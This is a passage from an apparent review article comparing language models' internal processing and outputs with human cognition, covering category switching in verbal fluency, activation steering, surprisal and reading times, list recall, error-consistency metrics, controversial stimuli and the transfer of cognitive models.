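They then looked at the probabilities in the later intermediate layers. The average probability of a word from the current category was 0.0035 when the person stayed in that category and 0.0008 when the person switched. The average for words from other categories hardly changed, at 0.0005 and 0.0007, so the current category lost most of its advantage at a switch. We would expect this if a model runs short of good candidates, and explaining it does not require a separate decision to leave the category.

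To find out whether switches leave a recognisable trace in a model's internal activations, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes those activations as input. They measured its success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen switch a higher score than a randomly chosen non-switch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

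On real human lists, the probe scored only 0.57, while a classifier that used the model's output probabilities scored 0.75. The model computes those probabilities from its activations, so the low score may partly reflect the probe being too crude. The team then built examples in which the next animal was especially close in meaning to the earlier ones or especially far from them, and the probe scored between 0.96 and 0.98. However, a probe that succeeds only on extreme examples may be detecting distance in meaning rather than a process of switching.

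Zarrieß, Junker and colleagues (2025), in *Components of Creativity*, used lists that 100 German speakers had typed for ten categories, including animals, hobbies and body parts. They fed the lists to eight fairly small models, among them BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and recorded the models' probabilities and attention. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier words when it processes the current one. A model has many attention heads, each of which assigns its own weights to those words. The team measured, among other things, how much these weights differed between heads in the same layer.

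The team first predicted switches from a word's position in the list, its typicality and the difficulty of the category. They then used a chi-square test to check how much each model measure improved the prediction. Values above about 3.8 are significant. Differences between attention heads improved the prediction for every model, with values from 64 to 106. Surprisal, which is higher for less probable words, was less consistent, with values from 3 to 64.

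Adding the similarity of neighbouring words to the baseline reduced the contribution of attention to between 29 and 71. Adding people's pauses reduced it further, to between 4 and 25. The attention measure therefore seems to carry some of the same information as human pauses. However, the models were processing lists that people wrote, and a model could track human switches in this way without producing similar ones itself.

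The details are less reliable than the general pattern. According to the paper's text, the attention measure was no longer significant for GPT-2 and T5 once pauses were included, but the results table marks it as significant for both. For another attention measure, two XGLM models of different sizes have the same values to two decimals in every comparison in the table, which suggests an error.

### Candidate words inside the model

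Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, studied models as they produced their own lists. They used five open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and repeated each experiment 100 times. They defined a switch as any move to an animal that shared no category with the one before it. As in the human lists, the next word was less probable at a switch than within a cluster.

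The researchers used the Jacobian lens to see what came before a switch. A Jacobian describes how small changes in one set of numbers affect another set, in this case how changes in a middle layer affect the final layer, from which the model produces its words. The lens uses this to convert the activations in a middle layer into a score for each word, which roughly indicates how likely the model is to produce that word or something related. Ready-made lenses were available for four of the five models.

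The researchers took the 25 words with the highest scores and counted those that belonged to the current category and had not yet appeared in the list. If a model was naming water animals and had already said "shark", for example, the count might include "squid" and "seal" but not "shark". Models were more likely to switch to another category when the count was lower, with correlations of roughly −0.3 to −0.5.

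A simpler explanation is that every category contains a limited number of animals, so a model must eventually leave it. Leckie and colleagues therefore compared their count from the lens with the total number of unnamed animals in the category. They divided each model's layers into five bands by depth. In the larger Gemma model, the lens count predicted switches significantly better than the total did in four of the five bands. It did so only in the last band in the smaller Gemma and the 8-billion-parameter Llama, and in no band in Qwen. Leckie and colleagues report that the result holds for all models except Qwen, but this is true only in the band where each model's effect was strongest.

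The finding also does little to settle the dispute between the foraging and random-walk models. The foraging model predicts that switching will rise as good candidates run out, but switching would also rise under any procedure that draws from the most active candidates, and a random walk also moves on from used-up clusters.

The score for a category label such as "water" rose before the model switched to water animals, but most of the increase came at the switch. In the larger Gemma model, the relevant label scored 0.16 higher than unrelated labels just before the switch and 1.71 higher at the switch. Scores for unrelated labels also rose beforehand, then dropped sharply. Leckie and colleagues suggest that several categories compete and that the one with the highest activation suppresses the others.

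### Making a model switch

All of these signals could be by-products. A barometer predicts rain, but moving its needle does not change the weather. To check, the researchers used steering. They left the prompt alone and added a vector to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h → h + s × r × d.

Here d is a direction of length one, r is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and s sets the strength of the push. For most models s was 0.5, so the push was half as long as a typical activation vector.

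In one experiment, the researchers added a direction representing a target category while the model was naming animals from another category. With a direction averaged over the animals in the target category, the larger Gemma model named one of them next in 68% of cases at its most effective layer, compared with 45% for a direction based on a label such as "water". The 68% result came from layer 40 of 42, where adding a direction for certain animals is close to directly raising their output probabilities. Label steering worked best in the middle or later-middle layers of most models, so it is better evidence that a general representation of the category influences the choice.

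In a second experiment, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations that represents switching in general. They trained a classifier on activations from just before each word and tested it on categories left out of training. Its AUROC reached 0.72 in the larger Gemma model. Activations also moved further along this direction as a cluster went on, much as activity in the hippocampus and cerebellum rises before people switch.

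Pushing the larger Gemma model along the direction raised its switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate to 0.07. In every model, the chosen direction had a significantly larger effect at the best layers than random directions of the same strength. However, the results varied between layers, and attempts to reduce switching worked less well in the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

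Steering thus shows that changing activity along this direction changes how often the model switches, which a correlation could not show. But the model may not normally switch this way, since such a large push may produce activations that rarely occur otherwise. In the paper's example of the larger Gemma model being pushed to stay in its category, the 21 animals shown included "cow" four times and "goat" four times. A person scoring a fluency test would reject these repetitions, so some of the drop in switching came from repetition rather than a more thorough search.

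### Common and rare words

People tend to name common animals before rare ones, but none of these fluency studies set out to measure whether models do the same. The evidence on word frequency in language models comes mainly from studies of reading. People spend longer on rare and unexpected words, so researchers test whether a model's surprisal for each word predicts how long people take to read it.

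Early work found that better language models predicted reading times better. The relationship reversed with the larger models of recent years. Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, tested four families of models on four collections of reading times for stories, newspaper editorials, a detective novel and short passages. The smaller models generally fitted the reading times better. When they divided the words into five groups by frequency, the larger models' disadvantage was greatest for the rarest words.

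Suppose a text about a zoo contains the word "okapi". A small model might give the word a probability of 1/1,024 and a large model 1/16. Its surprisal, the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, is then 10 for the small model and 4 for the large one. If readers pause over "okapi" for as long as a surprisal of 10 would suggest, the large model's surprisal underestimates the pause because the model predicts the word better than readers do.

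In the Pythia models, this difference developed during training. In the first 256 steps, models of all sizes mainly learned to predict common words. They then improved on rarer words, and their fit to human reading times rose until about step 1,000, when they had processed about two billion words and pieces of words. After that, they kept getting better at predicting rare words, especially the larger models, but their fit to reading times got worse. The larger models made more use of distant context and had learned stronger associations between nearby words.

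Later studies have extended the finding. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) reports that the trend is not due to the models having already seen the test texts in training, a problem known as data leakage. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) found the same trend in brain scans. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese reading, discusses another explanation based on word type. Larger models tend to underestimate reading times for names and overestimate them for function words, such as "of" and "the" in English.

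Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose that reading speed depends mostly on simple statistics about short sequences of words. The eyes usually stay on a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and planning the next eye movement takes more than 100 milliseconds of that time. This leaves little time for the full meaning of the preceding text to affect when the eyes move on. In their data, reading times correlated best with the frequency of single words and word pairs, and less well with the statistics of longer sequences.

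They also followed ten Pythia models through training. In almost all cases, a model's surprisal predicted reading times best when it most resembled these simple statistics. This fits the proposal, but many other properties of a model also change during training. The authors do not claim to explain every effect of context on reading.

If people read with a limited memory for context, giving a model similar limits might make it more human-like. Michaelov and Levy cite several studies in which a shorter context or a preference for recent words improved the fit to reading times. But *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) reports that models whose memory of earlier words fades learned language better but predicted reading times worse. This is close to an experiment on the causal claim, since the researchers changed the models' memory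 and measured how well their predictions matched human reading times. It suggests that adding one human-like feature to a model does not reliably make its other behaviour more human-like. The reading times came from ordinary stories and news articles, so the experiment does not show what would happen with unfamiliar inputs.

*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It concerns garden-path sentences, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell," which lead readers towards a wrong interpretation. The researchers estimate the relationship between surprisal and reading time on ordinary sentences, then use it to predict how much people slow down on garden-path sentences. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, the same relationship would hold for both. But studies usually find that models are less surprised than people, so the relationship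 from ordinary sentences predicts too small a slowdown. The study examines whether this is because models keep more interpretations of a sentence open than people can.

### Recalling a list in order

In a free recall experiment, people study a list of words and then recall them in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall another that was near it in the list, and they favour the words that came after it over those that came before. The context maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains both tendencies with a mental context that changes gradually:

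tᵢ = ρtᵢ₋₁ + βcᵢ.

The context t after word i combines the previous context with c, the context that the new word brings to mind. The parameter β controls how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps the length of the context vector constant. If β is 0.7 and the words on the list are unrelated, the latest word has a weight of 0.70 in the context, the one before it 0.50 and the one before that 0.36. Neighbouring words therefore have similar contexts, and recalling one makes the others easier to recall. If β is 1, the context reflects only the latest word, and the model repeats the list in strict order.

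*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) connects CMR with induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has already seen. If a text contains "cat table" and later "cat" again, an induction head finds the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of "table". In one version, a first head retrieves the position of the earlier "cat" and a second head uses it to find the next word. Similarly, in CMR, a word retrieves the context in which it appeared, and that context retrieves other words. *Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Attention Mechanistically Map to the Architecture of Human Memory* (2025) makes a related comparison for an older type of network designed for translation.

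Li and colleagues gave GPT-2 a random sequence of words twice and measured where its induction heads attended during the repetition. The heads gave more weight to words near the current word's first occurrence than to distant ones, and more to words after it than to words before it. This resembles the human pattern, but the result describes attention inside the model, not which words the model produces.

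In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 common words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list and recorded the probability of each word coming next. They averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to cancel out associations between words. In five of the eight model versions they tested, probability peaked clearly at the word that had originally followed the repeated one. The repeated word's other neighbours had almost no advantage. After recalling a word, people also favour the one that followed it, but they are more likely than usual to recall the word before it and others nearby too. The models thus behaved more like CMR with β close to 1 than like people.

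Disabling the induction heads reduced this preference. In one version of Mistral, the probability of the next word was 0.043 with one induction head disabled and 0.014 with 100 disabled, whereas disabling 100 other heads raised it to 0.069. When Llama had to repeat a list of 14 letters, disabling 50 induction heads lowered the probability that it would recall the next letter from 0.98 to 0.28, while disabling 50 random heads lowered it only to 0.90. Induction heads therefore contribute to ordered recall in these models, though the pattern they produce is narrower than the human one.

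People also remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle, which psychologists call the serial position effect. Bajaj and colleagues found a slight advantage for the end of the list in three of the four model families, but none for the beginning. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reported no effect in GPT-4.1, which recognised every word in lists of 12. This comparison is weak because perfect scores can't show differences between positions. Cao and colleagues also compared the model's recognition with a human curve for recall, and the human curve for recognition is usually flatter. They cite other work in which models used information in the middle of long inputs less well, so the effect may appear only when the task is hard enough.

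Other memory effects were easier to find. One is the fan effect, in which people make more errors or respond more slowly when a person or place appears in several facts they have learned. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 sentences that each placed a person in a location, then asked whether certain pairs had appeared. The model's accuracy fell from 0.991 to 0.915 when each person and place occurred in two facts instead of one. In one human experiment, such overlap slowed retrieval but didn't lower the accuracy people eventually reached. Another found lower accuracy too, so the size of the human effect depends on the measure.

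The study also used inputs that neither people nor models would have seen before. In one test, the researchers replaced the names of people, places or both with nonsense strings, and accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.968. The model recognised slightly fewer of the pairs it had studied and wrongly accepted slightly more of the others. People also make both kinds of error more often with made-up words, but Cao and colleagues count the result as a difference from people because the model's drop in accuracy was so small.

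In another test, the researchers generated new identifiers for objects and locations and let each appear in up to 20 pairs. The model still recognised nearly all the pairs it had studied, but its rate of wrongly accepting new combinations rose from 0.169 to 0.525. The fan effect therefore persisted with unfamiliar material, although they compared the model with published human results, not with people who took the same test.

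The match was less convincing for false memories. After studying words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", people often wrongly remember "sleep". GPT-4.1 accepted words like "sleep" as studied 11.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% for other unstudied words, and two smaller open models rejected all of them.

### Which signatures match

The fluency studies used only ordinary categories, so they cannot show whether models that retrieve words in a human-like pattern also give human-like answers on strange material. The list-recall experiments used random sequences, but the words were familiar and no people were tested on the same sequences. In the table, "unfamiliar" means material unlike what the researchers used when they first observed or fitted the pattern.

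| Signature in people | Result in language models | Unfamiliar inputs tested? |
|---|---|---|
| **Matched** | | |
| Related animals come in runs, with typical moves between categories | Transitions correlate at 0.70 with people's (Lacosse and colleagues) | No |
| Switches are harder than staying in a cluster | Words at switches have lower probability (Leckie and colleagues) | No |
| **Matched in shape but not size** | | |
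| Frequent switching | Switch ratio of 0.40, compared with 0.55 (Lacosse and colleagues) | No |
| More errors when facts overlap | Clear effect, but in accuracy only, as models have no comparable response time (Cao and colleagues) | Yes, made-up identifiers |
| Worse memory for meaningless material | Same direction, very small drop (Cao and colleagues) | Yes, nonsense strings |
| False memory for related words | Weak in GPT-4.1, absent in two open models (Cao and colleagues) | No |
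| Slower reading of garden-path sentences | Surprisal predicts too small a slowdown (*Why are language models less surprised than humans?*) | Yes, relative to the ordinary sentences used for fitting |
| **Not matched** | | |
| Large, unpredictable steps and a wide spread of animals | No temperature matched all three measures (Paris-Colombo and colleagues) | No |
| Long pauses on rare words | Larger models underestimate them (Oh and colleagues) | No |
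| Recall of neighbours on both sides of a word | Models favour only the next word, or show little preference (Bajaj and colleagues) | Random orders of familiar words, without matching human data |
| Better memory for the start and end of a list | No effect in short lists, where scores were perfect (Cao and colleagues) | No |

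## Measuring agreement with people on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers testing whether a model responds to unfamiliar inputs as people do have to decide which inputs are unfamiliar, and to whom. They also need a measure of agreement that captures more than accuracy, and a human benchmark to compare the results with.

### What counts as unfamiliar

For a model, researchers can define an out-of-distribution (OOD) input by its distance from the training data. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that process both images and text, distinguishes two ways inputs can differ from that data. In a semantic shift, the inputs belong to categories that never occur in training, such as okapis for a model trained only on pets. In a covariate shift, the categories are the same but the inputs look different, as when a model trained on photographs of dogs is shown pencil sketches of them.

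Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* that human knowledge comes from a lifetime of varied experience, so there is no equivalent of a training set to check when we want to know if an image is new to someone. Checking is also hard for language models whose developers keep the training data secret. In *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024) instead searched C4, a large public collection of web text, for 798 adjective-noun pairs. They found no occurrence of 180 of the pairs and treated these as new to both models and people. This is reasonable, but a phrase missing from C4 could still appear in a model's undisclosed data.

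Researchers can also keep the items familiar and change the structure of the task. Instead of naming animals in any order, people and models could name them from smallest to largest. Few people have practised retrieving animals that way. Researchers have no agreed measure of how much a new task differs from an old one, so they have to describe exactly what they changed.

A third definition measures how far an input is out of distribution by how much people's accuracy falls on it. This puts very different inputs on one scale and requires no knowledge of anyone's training. But difficulty differs from unfamiliarity. A dog in thick fog is hard to recognise even though dogs are familiar, while some new phrases are easy to understand. Ross and colleagues report that people's judgments varied about as much for common word pairs as for pairs missing from C4.

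### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency as a way to compare models with people item by item. It measures how often two responders are both right or both wrong, corrected for the agreement we would expect from their accuracies alone:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Suppose that a person gets 80 of 100 items right and a model gets 70 right, with this overlap:

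| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 |

They agree on 62 + 12 = 74 items. By chance, we would expect them to agree on 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of the items. Error consistency is therefore (0.74 − 0.62) / 0.38, or about 0.32. A score of 1 means they get exactly the same items right, 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and a negative score means they agree less often than that.

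The correction doesn't completely remove the influence of accuracy. In the example, the model makes ten more errors than the person, so they could agree on at most 90 items and score at most 0.74. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that a model with perfect accuracy always scores 0 against a person who makes errors.

They also explain the score more intuitively, using a hypothetical model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some items and responds independently on the rest. If the model and the person are equally accurate, error consistency equals the share of copied results. In the example, where the accuracies differ, a score of 0.32 corresponds to copying 37.5% of the person's results. If the person gets exactly half the items right, the score equals the copied share whatever the model's accuracy. Klein and colleagues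 therefore recommend such items for comparing models of different accuracy, though they generally advise aiming for about 75% correct.

Error consistency is also noisy. With 400 items, the 95% confidence interval can span about 0.2, and Klein and colleagues suggest using at least 1,000 items per responder. They reanalysed data from 52 vision models and confirmed that people agree more with each other than with the models. But every model's confidence interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. This overlap is a problem for testing whether models with a more human-like process agree more with people, because the test depends on telling models apart.

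Geirhos and colleagues wanted to use error consistency to learn about how systems process inputs. They argue that two systems with the same strategy should make similar errors, but that similar errors do not prove a shared strategy. Researchers who ask whether human-like processing predicts agreement with people should not count error consistency as evidence of both, because they would then be using agreement to predict agreement.

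### Wrong answers and graded answers

Error consistency ignores which wrong answer each responder gives. In *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with two equally accurate systems, one that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes them for books. Their alternative, misclassification agreement, takes only the items that both responders got wrong and measures how often they gave the same wrong answer, again corrected for chance.

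In the example above, the person and the model are both wrong on 12 of the 100 items. If they gave the same wrong answer on six of these, and chance would produce a match 20% of the time, misclassification agreement is (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.8, or about 0.38. The score depends on only those 12 items, so it takes even more data to estimate well. It is no use for yes-or-no questions, because a person and a model that are both wrong always give the same answer.

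Many questions, such as how typical an animal the okapi is, have no right answer. For these, researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns with the responses people give. Suppose seven of ten people choose the first of two options. One model gives that option a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.99. Both favour the majority choice, so a measure that only counts matching choices scores them equally. The average negative log-likelihood per person, using natural logarithms, is 0.61 for the first model and 1.39 for the second. The second does worse than a model that gives each option a probability of 0.5, which scores 0.69, because it gives the option that three people chose a probability of only 0.01.

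Ross and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can matter. People rated on a five-point scale whether, for example, a fake watch is a watch. One measure counted a model as successful if its rating fell within one standard deviation of the human average. A crude rule that always answered "Definitely yes" for ordinary adjectives and "Unsure" for adjectives like "fake" did well. Only the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did better. The team then compared the full distributions of ratings, using a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones. Llama 3 scored 0.17. The crude rule scored 0.40, which was worse than the 0.34 for treating all five answers as equally likely.

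### The human ceiling

The human ceiling, or noise ceiling, is how much people agree with one another. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) defines it as the best prediction possible given the randomness in human responses.

The results in *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) are hard to interpret without an estimate of the highest agreement with people that a model could reach. In one experiment, 60 Italian speakers saw a real word with two invented ones, such as "alcolismo" (alcoholism) with "enfi" and "mavinchi", and chose the invented word closer in meaning to the real one. Five language models matched individual people's choices 49% to 59% of the time, depending on the model and its instructions. fastText, a much simpler program that builds word vectors from short sequences of letters, matched them 66% of the time.

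People often disagreed with each other. Their choices were about as evenly divided as a 71% to 29% split, judging by the average entropy that Chen and colleagues report. Even a model that always picked the more popular word would match at most about 71% of individual choices. fastText's 66% is roughly three quarters of the way from guessing to that ceiling, so it is a better result than it seems when compared with 100%.

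Researchers usually estimate the ceiling as a range. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) had ten people judge each image. For the lower bound, they predicted each person's response from the majority of the other nine. For the upper bound, they used the majority of all ten, which makes the prediction slightly too easy because that majority includes the person's own response.

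The ceiling on a model's agreement with people should be measured separately for unfamiliar inputs. People may agree with each other less on these inputs, and a model's agreement with them would then fall even if the model were as human-like as before.

### When the ranking depends on difficulty

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues applied the human-difficulty definition to an existing set of pictures of everyday objects, which people and models had sorted into 16 categories. The pictures included blurred, noisy and low-contrast versions, among others. Each combination of distortion and strength counted as one condition, and each of the 65 conditions had four people.

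The team scored each condition by how far human accuracy fell below its level on undistorted pictures:

OOD score = (average on distorted pictures − average on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation on undistorted pictures.

They first converted each accuracy a to ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. On undistorted pictures, the converted accuracies averaged 2.14, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%, with a standard deviation of 0.28. A condition in which people average 60% has a converted value of about 0.41, so its score is (0.41 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −6.2.

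In seven conditions, including sketches and pictures turned on their side, people did not do significantly worse than on undistorted pictures, by a strict threshold. A sketch can therefore be almost ordinary for people even if it is far from the training data of a model that has seen only photographs. But with four people per condition, the test could easily miss a moderate drop in accuracy.

A statistical clustering method divided the scores into four regimes: reference, near-OOD, far-OOD and extreme-OOD. People's accuracy in the extreme regime was no better than guessing, so the comparison with models excluded it. Under moderate (near-OOD) distortion, people tended to fail on the same pictures and often made the same mistake. Under severe (far-OOD) distortion, their errors had less in common. In some low-contrast conditions, people largely recognised the same pictures but gave different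 wrong answers for the rest, so error consistency was high and misclassification agreement was low.

Xu and colleagues compared 31 models from three families: convolutional networks, which detect local patterns by passing small filters over an image; vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and use attention to relate them; and vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. For each model, they averaged its error consistency and misclassification agreement with people, then divided the result by the same average computed between people.

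Vision-language models ranked high for agreement with people under both moderate and severe distortion. Convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did under moderate distortion but less under severe distortion, where the convolutional networks' error consistency fell almost to zero for blurred and noisy pictures. Xu and colleagues reverse this comparison in their introduction, but their abstract and detailed results support the version given here. No model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other.

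The transformers were often more accurate than the convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, so general weakness does not explain their lower agreement with people under moderate distortion. The reversal may not be due to design, because the models also differed in their training data and the team counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a transformer. The results are also less stable under severe distortion, because they are divided by the agreement among people, which is low in that range.

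A researcher who tested only moderate distortion would rank these two families in the opposite order from one who tested only severe distortion. Pooling the conditions could hide the difference completely. Anyone who claims that human-like processing predicts agreement with people on unfamiliar inputs should therefore specify how hard those inputs are for people.

### Inputs on which models disagree

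Models that do well on ordinary inputs mostly give the same answers, so those inputs reveal little about which model is more human-like. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, created images that make models disagree. To make one model see a 7 and another see a 3, a program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase

min{P₁(7), P₂(3)},

the smaller of the two models' probabilities for their assigned digits. This is high only if both models are confident. The researchers used a slightly longer formula that also requires each model to reject the other's digit. They then showed the image to people, who cannot agree with both models.

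Thirty people judged 720 such images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and the researchers compared their judgments with those of nine models. Many images that standard classifiers confidently read as digits were meaningless to people. A generative model, which learns what each digit looks like and not just how to tell digits apart, predicted human judgments best overall, but the standard classifiers did better on the ordinary digits alone. In a second experiment, with small colour photographs, the best model overall was again not the best on ordinary images. No model in either experiment predicted a person's judgments as well as other people's judgments did.

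The same approach works for text. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022) compared nine models, ranging from counts of word pairs to GPT-2. A hundred English speakers chose which of two eight-word sentences they would be more likely to come across. On random pairs of sentences from Reddit, the models did not differ significantly, and even the word-pair counts predicted people's choices well.

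The differences appeared when the researchers picked pairs on which two models disagreed. GPT-2 and another neural network, RoBERTa, predicted people's choices best, and the word-pair counts did worst. GPT-2 still made obvious mistakes, such as rating "Where is Vernon Roche when you need him" as more probable than "Rust is generally caused by salt and sand". All ten people who saw this pair chose the sentence about rust. In another test, the researchers changed words in natural sentences without lowering their probability under a given model. People usually preferred the original sentence, and every model, including GPT-2, predicted their choices worse than guessing.

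Scores on such inputs are easy to misread because when two models choose different options and a person must pick one of them, the models' scores add up to 100%. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 controversial images using four classifiers trained to resist small, misleading changes to images. Sixty people chose between the two categories that the models had picked for each image, such as lion and race car. The classifiers agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of choices, while the majority choice among other people matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

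The average across the four classifiers had to be about 50%, because each image was made so that two of them would disagree. One classifier could still have scored far above the rest if it had categorised images as people do, but none did. On images aimed at other models, the same classifiers agreed with people on 65% to 72% of choices. Another 17 classifiers, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people on 67% of choices on average, compared with 81% between two people. These figures are a better guide to how a model usually does on strange images, while the images aimed at it show how badly it can fail. Reznik and colleagues found no significant relationship between how robust the 17 classifiers were and how well they agreed with people.

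### Choosing unfamiliar words and concepts

For tasks such as naming animals, researchers could instead ask for items in a new category, such as things to save from a burning house, which most people have to make up on the spot. This category has no official list of members, so researchers need people's own lists to judge a model's. It may also be less new to the model than to people, since the model's training text could contain such lists.

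New combinations of familiar words are easier to check. Ross and colleagues found that most of their models did about as well on adjective-noun pairs missing from C4 as on common pairs. But the best models matched the distribution of human ratings on at most 75% of the pairs, and had trouble with unusual cases such as whether a homemade cat is a cat. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) raises the possibility that a model reasons from similar phrases it has already learned instead of combining the meanings of the two words. Agreement with people on a new phrase does not show which of these the model did, or whether people did the same.

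Invented words avoid the problem of prior knowledge, but models and people may break them up differently. GPT-4o splits the invented Italian word "mesetta" into "mes" and the real Italian ending "etta", but cuts "silargloipe" into four pieces with no obvious meaning. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues asked people and models which of two real words was closer in meaning to an invented word. Four of the five models, all released in 2024 or 2025, now did better than chance under at least one set of instructions, with agreement of 58% to 60%.

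The models' answers were unstable. Across the two experiments, they gave the same answer in all three runs on only 16% to 60% of items, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. Their low agreement with people may therefore partly reflect the lack of a settled preference. Chen and colleagues used the majority answer from the three runs, but three runs are too few to remove much of this noise. Telling the models to answer as young native speakers of Italian made no consistent difference.

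*Evidence for systematic semantic structure in individual letters* (2026) reports much higher agreement on invented words. The consensus of three language models matched human choices on 80.8% of 440 items. This is a percentage of items, whereas Chen and colleagues counted individual people's choices, which lowers the highest possible score. The researchers had also used the models to screen the words, which may have favoured items with a clear answer.

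High accuracy on invented words does not show that a model responds as people do. In *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026), models trained on Spanish verbs produced the expected stem for 15 invented verbs more often than people did, with accuracies of up to 49% compared with a human average of 33%.

Rare words, such as "okapi", are more natural than invented ones, but a word that is rare for people can be familiar to a model. Oh and colleagues found that large language models predict rare words better than readers do. Researchers therefore need to check that participants know each word, and to report how often it occurs in text like the model's training data.

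Rewording a question changes the input but keeps the items the same. People have to answer the new version too, because their responses may also change. Ross and colleagues added short descriptions that made one answer more natural. For example, a fake crowd is more of a crowd if it is made up of paid actors than if it is made up of painted dummies. People's ratings moved towards "yes" or "no" depending on the description. All the models moved towards "yes" when the description favoured it, but only three moved significantly towards "no". The others had given fewer "yes" answers without a description, so their answers could not shift as far towards "no". This kind of comparison therefore also needs responses to the original wording from both people and models.

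## Whether models built on cognitive theory predict people better in new settings

A cognitive model is built on an assumption about how people arrive at a response, while a flexible machine-learning method starts with almost no assumptions and searches for any pattern that predicts the data. If human-like processing helps a model respond as people do in new settings, cognitive models should lose less accuracy than flexible methods when the people, the materials or the task change. Most of the evidence comes from choices between gambles, where researchers have many comparable datasets.

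### Why a good fit is weak evidence

Psychologists usually support a cognitive model by fitting it, which means adjusting its free parameters until its output matches the data. In 2000, Roberts and Pashler argued that a good fit teaches us little unless many other plausible results would have contradicted the model. Suppose that people recall 60% of a list. A model that can produce any figure from 0% to 100%, depending on its parameters, will match this result, but it would have matched any other too. If a model allows only figures between 55% and 65%, the match is much more impressive. Popov writes in *If God Handed Us the Ground-Truth Theory of Memory* that researchers still rarely report what readers need to judge how impressive a fit is.

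Busemeyer and Wang proposed a stricter test in the same year. Researchers estimate a model's parameters in one set of conditions, then keep them fixed and predict what people will do in different conditions. Ordinary cross-validation also holds back some data, but usually from the same task, so a model can pass by learning details peculiar to that task.

Popov goes further and considers a theory of memory complete only when it predicts exactly how individual people will perform in any new memory task. Researchers could measure each person's parameters with a standard set of tests, but could not refit the model to the new task. Popov compares the current practice of refitting to estimating one mass for the Earth to explain its orbit around the Sun and another to explain the Moon's orbit around the Earth.

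In 2022, Oberauer and colleagues designed a new task to test SOB-CS, a model of how people recall lists in order. The task tested the model's assumption that people encode new information more strongly than familiar information. They kept the model's parameters at their usual values, and the effects they found did not match the predicted sizes. Changing the parameters could have made the predicted effect smaller, so the usual practice of refitting might have turned this failure into a success.

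Even this kind of test does not directly reveal the underlying process. A model with the right central idea can fail because of a side assumption, such as how attentive participants are. A model can also succeed for the wrong reasons. Popov notes that Ptolemy, Copernicus and Tycho Brahe all accounted for the apparent backward motion of the planets with very different models of the solar system.

### Valuing lotteries in 44 groups of people

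*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared theory-based and flexible models using data on certainty equivalents. A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the guaranteed amount of money they consider equally good. For example, someone who values a 50% chance of $10 the same as a guaranteed $3 has a certainty equivalent of $3. The data came from 14 papers and covered 44 groups of participants, with 72 to 8,906 observations per group. One study of risk-taking in different countries supplied 30 of the groups.

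The first economic model was expected utility theory. It assumes that people convert each prize into a subjective value, weight that value by the prize's probability and add up the results. The version here has one free parameter, which controls how quickly extra money loses its value. The second was cumulative prospect theory, which also allows people to treat losses differently from gains and to distort probabilities. If a lottery pays z₁ with probability p and z₂ otherwise, its value is

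w(p)v(z₁) + [1 − w(p)]v(z₂),

where v is the subjective value of a prize and w(p) is the weight a person gives to the probability:

w(p) = δpᵞ / [δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ].

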